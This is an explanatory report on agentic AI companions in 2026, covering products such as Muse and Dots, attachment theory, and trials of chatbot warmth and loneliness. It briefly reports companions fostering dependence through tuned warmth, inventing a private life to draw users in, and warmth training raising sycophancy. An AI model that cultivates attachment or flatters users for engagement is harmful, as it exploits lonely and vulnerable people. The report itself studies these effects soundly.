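# AI companions that can act: attachment, memory, engagement metrics and the duty of care

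## What an AI companion with tools is

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Some, such as Replika, are apps made for this purpose. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people choose to use this way. For most of their history, these systems could only talk with the user, and they did very little between messages.

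In 2026 the large AI companies released assistants that remember past conversations, keep working while the user is away, message the user first, and use tools to send email, book appointments and make payments. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026), a study of how people build and live with such systems, calls a companion with these capabilities an agentic AI companion. "Agentic" is the field's word for software that pursues a goal over several steps instead of answering one question at a time.

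### From language model to companion

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, a word or part of a word at a time. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of writing, then on examples and ratings of good conversation, so that its continuations are useful replies. After that, chatting with the model does not change it, and it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It can refer to what the user wrote two minutes ago because the app sends it the earlier conversation again with each new message.

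Much of what turns the model into a particular companion reaches it as text. The provider puts instructions ahead of the conversation, and the user normally does not see them. For a companion, these instructions describe a persona with a stable name, character and manner. Training also shapes the persona (ChatGPT and Claude differ in manner even without instructions), as does the user, who may choose a name, a face or a way of speaking.

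The other ingredient is a memory store, a set of records about the user or the relationship kept outside the model. A record may be a plain fact, such as the name of the user's sister, or an interpretation the model produced, such as that the user withdraws under stress. When a new conversation begins, software selects some of these records and gives them to the model along with the persona. The resulting character seems to have known the user for months. A persona and a memory store are enough for a companion that only talks.

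### From companion to agent

Tool access is a model's ability to act outside the conversation. The model only produces output, so it relies on the program around it to carry out actions. The developer describes the available tools in the prompt. To use one, the model produces a tool call, a short structured line that names the tool and fills in the details. The program recognises the call, carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. Permissions are the rules about which calls the program may carry out at once and which need the user's consent.

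Suppose a woman tells her companion app that she has had a rotten week and asks for a table somewhere quiet on Friday for herself and her friend Ana. The app sends the message to the provider's server, where a program assembles the prompt from the instructions and persona, a few memory records (one notes that Ana does not eat meat), the list of tools, the recent conversation and the new message. The model first outputs a tool call to search for restaurants with vegetarian dishes and a free table for two. The permissions allow the search because it doesn't commit anyone to anything, and the results go back to the model.

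The model's next output is a call to reserve a table and pay a deposit. Because this call spends money, the program holds it and shows the woman the restaurant's name and the sum. When she taps to approve, the program pays and sends the confirmation back to the model. The model then writes the reply she sees, in the persona's voice, telling her she has a table at half past seven and wishing her a better Friday than the rest of her week. Afterwards the model may write a new record for the memory store about the dinner, and perhaps about the bad week.

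So far, the woman has started every exchange. A heartbeat is a timer that runs the model even when the user has sent nothing. At each beat, the program sends the model the time, some memory records and an instruction to work out whether anything needs doing. On Saturday morning, the model might output nothing, a note for the memory store, or a message asking how dinner went. Such a message, which the system sends without being asked, is called a proactive message. An outside event can also trigger the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations that start when something changes in a connected app.

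Suppose the woman wants no messages before nine. The developer can set an enforced limit by writing the program to discard any message the model produces before then. Or the developer can set an instructed limit by telling the model in the prompt that she dislikes early messages, which works only if the model follows the instruction. She can't tell from her phone which kind of limit she has unless an early message arrives.

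Feng and colleagues examined how twelve open-source projects handle such choices. Four were companions, four were assistants, one was described in its documentation as both, and three were reusable components. The researchers did not study commercial products, and they read code and prompts without running anything, so the comparison shows what developers set up, not how the systems behaved. The companions and the assistants had the same kinds of memory, heartbeat and outreach mechanisms. On this evidence, the mechanisms alone do not distinguish a companion from an assistant. The assistants used them to keep tasks going. The companions more often stored the model's inferences about the user and the relationship, generated an account of what the agent had been doing while the user was away, and treated the relationship itself as a reason to get in touch.

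### Three ways to come by a companion

The company behind a companion app designs it for a relationship with the user and decides how its memory and outreach work. The user can customise it within the options the company offers. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known companion apps.

A general assistant becomes a companion through use. Feng and colleagues describe how people give ChatGPT or Claude a persona, supply it with memory and sustain the relationship themselves. The role can also develop gradually through repeated conversation, and people exchange advice about it in online communities. The provider may have intended the assistant for work or study, and the interface may not show when a user has begun to treat it as a companion.

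Other users build the companion themselves, joining a general-purpose model to memory files, timers and tools they choose. For the second half of their study, Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had done this. Nine described their agents as romantic partners, and the relationships had lasted between three months and two years. Some had added memory files to an official app, while others had written systems that connected several models. Six had never programmed before they started, which shows that building a companion no longer takes an engineer. The researchers found the women through public posts about their companions, so the interviews don't show how common the practice is. They do show a case in which the user, not a company, chose when the companion may write first.

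### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA in 1966. The program looked for keywords in a typed sentence and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a question or a prompt to continue. It had no language model, lasting memory or tools. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist, who might normally repeat a patient's words back to them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet still asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

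In 2017, the San Francisco company Luka launched Replika, a chatbot designed for an ongoing relationship with its user. Each user had a single companion that learned about them over time. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded and which opened to the public in September 2022, instead let users write characters that anyone could talk to.

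ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and Claude in 2023. Both conversed more fluently than the scripted programs before them, would take on a character if a user described one, and later gained memory across conversations. Although neither was released as a companion, people who would never have installed a companion app now had a program on their phone or work computer that could serve as one.

### The products of autumn 2026

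Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026 and began releasing it in the United States, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent learns from conversations and can act on details mentioned only once. For example, it might recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. The user can tell it to forget specific things. Social Media Today reported that it also draws on the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles. Muse makes unprompted suggestions, and one of Meta's promotional images shows it offering to order Halloween costumes. It keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval.

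Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and buy things. It pays through Stripe's Link service, which generates a one-time card to hide the real card details. Meta says that Muse checks with the person before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and that nothing it does reaches the internet unless a separate program, the Sentinel, approves it. Using a separate program is clearly an attempt to enforce limits on Muse, but Meta calls the Sentinel an agent, which suggests that a second model may make some of the judgements about what is risky.

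Meta also says that Muse does not share conversations with the company's advertising systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, points out that this promise will remain a policy until Meta ships a planned version whose contents the company cannot see.

The user supplies most of the companion's character. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes an interface like a text thread, where people can name the agent, create an avatar and customise how it communicates. Muse also works inside WhatsApp.

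OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later, on 29 September. A dot is an agent inside ChatGPT with its own computer in the cloud. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do on its own. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) reported that the dot then works in the background and contacts the user when it needs attention. At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could have one. On 28 October OpenAI began letting some of these subscribers exchange text messages with their dot, which can text only its own user and shares its memory between the text thread and the app. According to the OpenAI notes, the dot "will also text you proactively with updates that may be relevant for you".

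On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that dots "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that Plus users in the United States also gained Wallet, which completes purchases with the user's approval, and that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. A new screen lets users watch, stop or redirect background work. Ortiz, a self-described sceptic about agents, set up a dot, entered nothing further and began to receive notifications about things it had spotted.

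A dot looks like a colourful creature, and its user names it. Voorhees (2026) describes his own dot, Puck, in *OpenAI's Dots*. Puck could at first use only its own cloud computer, and it asked for each further permission when a task required it. Voorhees found this pace natural, and it made him comfortable letting Puck do more. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes Kicker, a dot that looked like a blue cloud and belonged to the technology journalist Casey Newton. Kicker turned down a radio interview that clashed with Newton's schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer.

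Google's version is a mode of its existing assistant. It began in May as Gemini Spark, a test for selected users, then went to paying subscribers and became Tasks in October. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that it would be free in six countries from 17 November. Users switch from Chat to Tasks in the Gemini app, or reach it by text or email. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026) reported that it can phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the calls work in all but five US states, and that card payments there use Visa and Mastercard tokens, which stand in for the card number.

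Gemini's Tasks feature initiates work mostly on a schedule. MobileSyrup's *Tasks in Gemini is now in Canada, can do your busywork* (2026) describes multi-step jobs that run in the background or on a recurring schedule. The Gemini app has been able to draw on a user's earlier chats since 2025, but it is less clear how much that memory affects what Tasks does. Tasks goes by the name Gemini, like the rest of the app, and Google's examples of its use are domestic. Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026) noted that Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who wrote the announcement, used Tasks to call car dealerships about a service for the family minivan.

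Users already have relationships with Replika, and Luka, the company behind it, has stated a plan to make it agentic. In early December 2026 it was still sold as a conversational companion. The software directory entry *Replika AI Companion* describes an AI friend that remembers personal details, converses by text, voice or video, and sends check-in messages unprompted. Paid plans start at $79.99 a year and add unlimited chat, full memory, voice calls and selfies. None of these features lets it buy or book anything for the user.

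### Helpers by description

Meta, OpenAI and Google all market these agents as help rather than friendship. Google's announcement is about putting Gemini to work, and Meta promises to take on tasks for people. OpenAI calls dots "proactive personal assistants" and, as quoted by Fried, "an extension of you", which is nearly the opposite of presenting them as somebody else. But Meta also says that talking to Muse "works just like messaging another person", and both Muse and dots have the parts of a companion: a name the user chooses, a customisable appearance, a memory and the ability to write first. Whether a particular dot or Muse becomes a companion depends on what its user does with it. Research so far has mostly measured companions that only talk.

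These products grew out of assistants with very large audiences. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* reports that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Google's parent company, Alphabet. One count is weekly and the other monthly, so they don't show which assistant has more users. If one in a hundred of OpenAI's weekly users treated its assistant as a confidant, that would be 12 million people. Fewer people have an agent that can act for them, because Dots requires a paid plan and Tasks is free in only six countries. Still, Technopolis News puts the reach of the free Gemini release alone at hundreds of millions.

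## Attachment, reliance and dependence

The term "attachment" comes from developmental psychology. John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to explain why small children protest fiercely when a parent leaves, and why the protest can turn to despair if the parent stays away. In *Attachment and Loss*, whose first volume appeared in 1969, he argued that infants are born with a tendency to stay close to a protective adult, because infants who strayed were less likely to survive. Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who worked with him, supplied much of the evidence by observing mothers and babies together. Later researchers applied the theory to adult couples.

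Four kinds of behaviour mark an attachment. The person seeks closeness to a particular other. The person goes to that other for comfort when upset or frightened, treating it as a safe haven. The other is also a secure base, whose support gives the person the confidence to try new things, as a toddler explores a playground while glancing back at her father on the bench. Separation from the other, or the threat of it, causes distress. The attachment is to that specific individual, so a toddler who wants her father will not settle for an equally kind stranger.

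An AI companion can attract at least some of this behaviour. It answers at any hour and does not lose patience. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this constant availability may let an AI work as both safe haven and secure base, but adds that the theory was developed around conscious human partners and may not fully apply to AI. The secure base has the least evidence behind it. Studies of companions mostly examine comfort and loss, and a person may go to a companion for comfort every night without becoming any bolder during the day.

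### Liking, trust and dependence

People can enjoy talking to a chatbot without being attached to it. If the app disappeared, they would find something else to do. Trust is distinct from both enjoyment and attachment. Someone may trust a chatbot's reading of a tenancy agreement without wanting its company, and a person who loves a companion may still check everything it says about medicine.

Bonds with media figures are a closer parallel to bonds with AI companions. In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the "parasocial" relationship that television viewers form with a presenter, whom they feel they know although the presenter has never heard of them. Some researchers use the same word for bonds with AI. But a companion replies in real time, adapts to what the user says and may remember it next month, so the exchange goes both ways even if the companion feels nothing.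 For this reason, Chen and colleagues argue that a purely one-sided model misses part of the experience.

Practical reliance means needing a system to get things done. The woman in the earlier example relies on her companion this way when she lets it book a restaurant, and she would rely on it more if it also kept her calendar. One way to tell reliance from attachment is to imagine replacing the system with another that has the same records and does the job equally well. Only an attached user would miss the old system.

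In this report, a person is emotionally dependent on a companion if they rely on it for emotional needs, find that reliance hard to reduce, and either lose other sources of support or are harmed as a result. Attachment doesn't require any of these. Most people are attached to a spouse, parent or friend whose death would devastate them, and that attachment is not considered a disorder.

One hypothetical user is a widower who talks to a companion for an hour every night. The companion has his late wife's name in its memory. He has been seeing his friends more since he started using it, partly because it asks about them. He seeks it out, takes comfort from it and would grieve if the company closed the app, so he is probably attached. But the conversations have not harmed him or displaced anything else in his life, so he is not dependent, even though his hours would put him among the heaviest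 users.

A woman who cannot skip a day without distress would probably find it hard to cut down, which meets the first condition. Whether she meets the second depends on the rest of her life. If she has stopped answering her sister's calls, or cannot work when the app is down, she is dependent. If she has a miserable evening and is fine the next morning, she looks more like someone whose partner is travelling. If any chatbot would calm her equally well, she needs the conversation and may not be attached to this companion in particular.

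These cases are invented, but they show that a good measure has to cover the rest of a person's life as well as the bond.

### Measuring the bond

To build the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI), Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 adults in China who had an emotional relationship with an AI, which 35 called a romantic partnership and 17 a friendship. They turned the interviews into statements, which 673 users then rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). They checked which answers tended to go together among the 474 users who saw the AI as more than a tool or assistant, and used the results to reduce the list to 20 statements in four groups.

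The first group, emotional realism, covers the sense that the bond is genuine and mutual. A typical statement is "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me." Separation anxiety covers fear of losing the AI, including heartbreak if a system update left it unable to recognise the user. Emotional investment covers confiding in the AI and looking after it ("I often proactively share my daily life with the AI"). Romantic intimacy covers flirtation, declarations of love and sexual conversation.

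Separation anxiety and confiding correspond to two of Bowlby's marks, but the HAABI has no group for the secure base. Average scores were 2.23 among people who saw the AI as a tool or assistant, 3.59 among those who saw it as a confidant, and 4.17 among those who called it a friend, partner or relative. Scores correlated more strongly with the share of a person's conversations that were emotional (0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match) than with the time spent each day (0.27), which supports the idea that hours of use are a poor measure of a bond.

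By design, the HAABI measures how strong a bond is, not whether it is good for the person, so the widower and the woman who cannot skip a day could easily get the same score. People with higher scores were also more likely to say that talking with the AI gave their lives meaning and made them optimistic. The results don't show how common such bonds are, because the researchers set quotas for each type of relationship. The respondents were all Chinese, were 23 years old on average, and answered only once.

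Older instruments borrow from research on couples. Yang and Oshio's 2025 Experiences in Human–AI Relationships Scale distinguishes anxiety (wanting the AI to keep expressing intimacy and commitment) from avoidance (preferring to keep it at a distance). Measuring dependence requires other questions. OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab, described below, used one questionnaire for emotional dependence and another for problematic use, alongside standard measures of loneliness and of contact with family and friends.

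### Looking after the companion

Users rated HAABI statements about trying to comfort the AI when it becomes emotional and finding ways to calm it down, which would be unusual in a study of other software. In the interviews, a few people described feeling guilty after neglecting the AI.

Linnea Laestadius and colleagues had found the same thing among Replika users several years earlier in *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2022), which analysed 582 posts about mental health written between 2017 and 2021 on a Reddit forum for Replika users. Some people described an emotional dependence that looked like dependence on another person. They believed that Replika had its own needs and feelings and that they had to attend to them, which the researchers called role-taking. Unlike most people who can't put down a game, a Replika user could feel obliged to log in for the bot's sake, and could find leaving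 hard for the same reason that it is hard to leave an unhappy friend.

The posts came from people who chose to write about their mental health in public, so we can't use them to estimate how many users feel this way. But they do show how a companion can burden users while comforting them. In an especially clear case from a newer study of private conversations, one woman told her companion, Alaric, that it had helped keep her alive, and also that she felt guilty for not making more time for it.

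### Overreliance in real conversations

That conversation comes from *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a taxonomy of overreliance and harm that Nguyen, Li and colleagues published in November 2026. They separate how a person relies on an AI from what happens to the person as a result. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and regard it as potentially harmless. It becomes overreliance when it grows compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the person's autonomy.

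The paper uses 44 earlier studies to list 14 behaviours that bear on overreliance and that a reader could spot in a transcript. It also lists 35 harms, compiled from another 69 studies, including work on human relationships. These harms range from sadness and lost confidence to damaged relationships with other people. The paper counts a harm only if the conversation links it to the AI, so it excludes grief that a user merely tells the companion about.

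The researchers then applied the taxonomy to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They left out histories that were only fictional role-play. Three to five people read each history, and the researchers kept only the labels a majority chose. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 histories (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They found harm in 12 histories (10.5%). The table shows how many times ten of the behaviours appeared, and in how many histories.

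| Behaviour | Instances | Histories |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the companion about one's private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treating it as a genuine companion with a life of its own | 457 | 58 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Seeking comfort or emotional support from it | 178 | 16 |
| Letting it settle emotionally important judgements | 87 | 13 |
| Distress when it fails to play its role | 42 | 8 |
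| Saying that only it can meet one's needs | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling less alone because of it | 7 | 4 |
| Having no need to talk to others | 5 | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 |

The 63.2% figure is easy to misread because the two most common behaviours it covers are telling the companion about one's life and treating it as a companion, which is more or less what the apps are for. Feeling less alone is also on the list, and most people would call that a benefit. The widower would show several of these behaviours on his first evening. Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm, and they look for recurring combinations. The rows at the bottom of the table, which are closest to dependence as defined here, contain very few cases.

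They may be empty partly because transcripts are poor evidence of compulsive use or social withdrawal. Of the 63 users whose records had usable dates, half had donated a history spanning about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show someone compulsively coming back. A user who has stopped seeing friends may also never mention it.

The 117 instances of harm were mostly bad feelings during the conversation: 37 of general negative emotion, 14 of anger and 9 of distress. For example, one man told Replika that his wife of 20 years had been unfaithful, and it replied by asking his name. Dependency came second with 19 instances, and one instance was a divorce. Counting dependency as a harm weakens the separation the taxonomy was meant to achieve. The reported association between seeking comfort from the AI and dependency partly reflects an overlap between the two labels.

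The behaviours were notably concentrated, with five histories holding 60.7% of all the messages that showed any of the 14. An average across users would hide these five people almost entirely.

### How many people are affected

OpenAI's data show the same concentration. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as affection, loneliness or dependence. They focused on very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, who had been among its top thousand users on at least one day. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

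The researchers also followed these heavy users for about three months. The emotional signs stayed level or declined in most of them but increased in a small group. Since OpenAI knew little about the users' lives, it could not tell whether the model or something else, such as a bereavement, had caused the increase.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company meant something close to dependence, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% comes to 1.2 million people. At the more recent figure of 1.2 billion users, the same share would be 1.8 million, though the share may have changed. OpenAI was also estimating a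 problem with its own product, and it could count only people whose messages showed signs of attachment.

Surveys of companionship produce far larger numbers because their questions are broader. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use was of general assistants such as ChatGPT. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent American surveys in which 4% of adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

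Younger people use AI for company more. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) reports the results of a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all the young people surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person. Using AI for company at some point is common, while a bond that pushes out the rest of life appears to be rare. These products are so popular, though, that even a rare problem affects a great many people.

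### What the trials found

Surveys can't show whether a companion changes the people who use it. To find out, researchers need to decide at random who uses what, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start.

The best evidence that companions help comes from short experiments. Julian De Freitas and colleagues report several in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). In one, talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, a companion reduced people's loneliness throughout a week of use. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect. These results are good evidence of short-term relief, but a week is too short for people to form a habit or lose touch with friends.

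*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT ran together. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each pairing one version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with one topic condition (personal, practical or no set topic). Of the 2,539 people who joined, 981 finished.

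The assigned version and topic had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Phang and colleagues, who published alongside the trial, reported that voice users did better than text users once the analysis adjusted for time spent. But the version a person received could affect how long they talked, and adjusting for something the treatment may have changed can create or hide differences. The finding of no significant effect is safer to rely on, although with about 109 people in each group, the trial could have missed small effects.

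The result that drew attention was that people who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever version they had, ended up worse on all four measures. The trial did not randomise how much people used it, and those who were already lonely or having a bad month may have talked to it more. Participants overall were slightly less lonely at the end and also socialised less, but every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether these changes would have happened anyway.

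Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing attachment itself. They modified Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, with a steering vector, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Strengthening the pattern made the model sound warmer, more personal and more eager for a relationship, while reversing it made the model sound cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations.

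At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. The gap in attachment, however, widened over the weeks. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Because the versions were assigned at random, the warm manner caused these differences.

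Most effects peaked at a moderate warmth setting, and the warmest version put some people off, so more warmth did not always mean more attachment. Giving the model access to earlier conversations made little difference to attachment or wellbeing, although it led people to see the model as slightly more of a friend.

At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model. This was a useful check on the questionnaires because it took up their time. The share who said goodbye did not differ on average between the warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

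The researchers borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. In 23% of participants, wanting rose over the month while liking fell. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The estimate rose to one in 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one. The researchers call the pattern a signal of dependency forming, but it does not establish wider harm. Someone who feels a bit sadder each week when a chat ends, and enjoys it a bit less, has not necessarily lost friends or sleep.

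The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, and the margin of error ruled out effects much larger than 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) in either direction. This is strong evidence that, for an average adult, talking to a warm model for a few minutes a day over a month is neither better nor worse for emotional health than spending the same time with a cold one. People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm and the political ones did some good, but the researchers did not assign people to the two studies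 at random.

Both four-week trials compared one kind of chatbot with another. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared a companion chatbot with no chatbot, in a smaller trial with 183 people. Half talked to the companion for ten minutes a day for three weeks, and the others played word games. Overall, the companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

All these trials have the same weakness because they gave people only limited time with a companion. People who talk to one for hours every night have usually chosen it themselves and may have had it for years. The lawsuits over deaths involve intense relationships with particular characters, which a trial that monitors volunteers for their safety isn't designed to reproduce.

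### Do companions make people lonely?

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and, about a year later, surveyed 439 of them again. It measured how much the chatbot had become part of their everyday lives, how much they used it for company and how much they told it about themselves.

People who used the AI intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how many had originally come for companionship. This fits the experience of some users of general assistants, who describe gradually starting to confide in something they first used as a tool. People who stayed strongly involved also had lower wellbeing at the end. They spent less time with others in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between involvement and lower wellbeing.

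The researchers read this as support for displacement, the idea that time with the companion replaces time with people. The effects were small. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start scored about 0.03 standard deviations lower on later wellbeing through continued use. A more serious problem is that the study measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with the latest chatbot use. The results therefore can't show whether users saw less of their friends because they were talking to a character, or talked to the character because their friends had moved away.

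Dropout adds to the uncertainty, as nearly 63% of the original group did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. People with lower wellbeing were more likely to return. The researchers corrected for differences they could measure. The returning group also included 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, and leaving them out did not change the main findings.

The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is more direct. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* describes research in which students were more likely to start a supportive conversation with a chatbot when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or needed to confide in someone. Those who often used chatbots socially did not necessarily become lonelier over time. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who were lonelier at the start showed more signs of emotion in their conversations. If lonelier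 people are more likely to turn to chatbots, that would produce the pattern in the Gallup survey, where young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, even if the AI had no effect on them.

Loneliness can lead people to use AI companions, and using them can also keep people lonely. A lonely student might turn to a chatbot, feel better that evening and put off joining a club, so that the relief helps keep her lonely. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, but no study described here has shown it happening. The evidence does support the claim that lonely people seek out companions. It is still reasonable to worry that companions make people lonely, especially heavy users, though trials so far have found no such effect from light use.

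Experiments have shown only brief benefits. A conversation can relieve loneliness, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, talking to the warm versions improved people's immediate mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than talking to the cold ones, though this advantage shrank over the month. The evidence for longer-lasting benefits is mainly users' own accounts. Some deserve to be taken seriously, including those of people who credit a companion with getting them through suicidal thoughts, but without a comparison group we can't know how many would have come through anyway.

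## How fluent conversation and a steady character create a bond

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warm manner made people somewhat more attached to a chatbot within a month, even though it offered them only conversation. Psychological theories that long predate language models could explain such a result. These theories overlap, and the evidence that they apply to current chatbots is stronger for some than for others.

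### Reacting to words as if to a person

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, at Stanford University, collected experiments in which people treated computers as they would treat each other, a pattern they called the media equation. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more kindly than those who used a different one, as if to spare its feelings. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Youngme Moon argued that such reactions are automatic. Language, turn-taking and a familiar social role trigger habits that people learned with each other, and people act on these habits before considering whether a computer has feelings.

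The effect may wear off as a machine becomes ordinary. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers in 2023, she did not find the effect. But Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello point out in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that a companion gives people far more social cues than a desktop computer does, and does so continuously.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) reports some reactions of this kind. Yun, Taranova and Wang built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for about a month. One man teased Day by claiming to eat pencils, then stopped because "it felt like I was being mean to someone". A woman noticed that she had started using exclamation marks because Day used them. These are interview remarks, with no comparison group, so they show that the reactions still happen but not how common they are.

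People can be polite to a machine without believing that it has a mind. In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors explain when people anthropomorphise, or see a human-like mind in something that isn't human. First, people know more about human minds than about any other kind, so they draw on that knowledge when something looks or sounds human. Second, they want to predict what things will do, and imagining a motive helps them explain odd behaviour. Third, they want company, so lonely people should be more likely to see a mind in a gadget or a pet.

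Chatbots plainly sound human. There is also some evidence that people want to explain odd behaviour. Day would sometimes say it was bored and change the subject, and participants took this as a sign that it had a mind of its own. The evidence on loneliness is less direct. Lonely students turn to chatbots more, as the previous section described, but people can want company from a program without believing that somebody is there. Fraser and colleagues conclude from earlier research that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense involvement.

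### Confiding without social risk

Friendships usually deepen as two people exchange confidences, which become more private over months. Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973, describes this process. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) summarises two studies in which Marita Skjuve and colleagues looked for it among Replika users, first interviewing 18 people and later following 25 for twelve weeks. The relationships mostly grew gradually, as the theory predicts, though people varied a great deal in how much they told the chatbot and how fast. Yun and colleagues review experiments in which people disclosed more intimate things when the chatbot shared things about itself.

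A chatbot has no private life to share, so it has to invent one, which can put users off. Day talked about leftover pizza and the coffee it had just made, and five of the 22 participants objected to claims of this sort. One woman said that hearing about Day's lunch should have drawn her in but "had the opposite effect".

A companion also removes most of the risk from confiding. It is available at three in the morning and has no mutual friends to tell. Two participants said they talked more freely because Day was a machine. One told it things about her relationship that she kept from her friends, because she didn't want them to think badly of her. The other said it was easier than telling a person who might be in your class the next week. But only four participants described this kind of safety, while eight held back to protect their privacy. The researchers had warned them that other people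 might read the chats, and one woman said she was afraid of being judged by the internet, not by the AI.

### How a persona is made

All of this could happen in a single evening with any chatbot, but a bond with a particular companion requires its character to stay the same from week to week.

Part of the character comes from training. A developer can train the model on thousands of replies written in the desired style, have people rate its replies, or have it revise its replies to fit written principles. Companies reveal little about their exact methods, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher note in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

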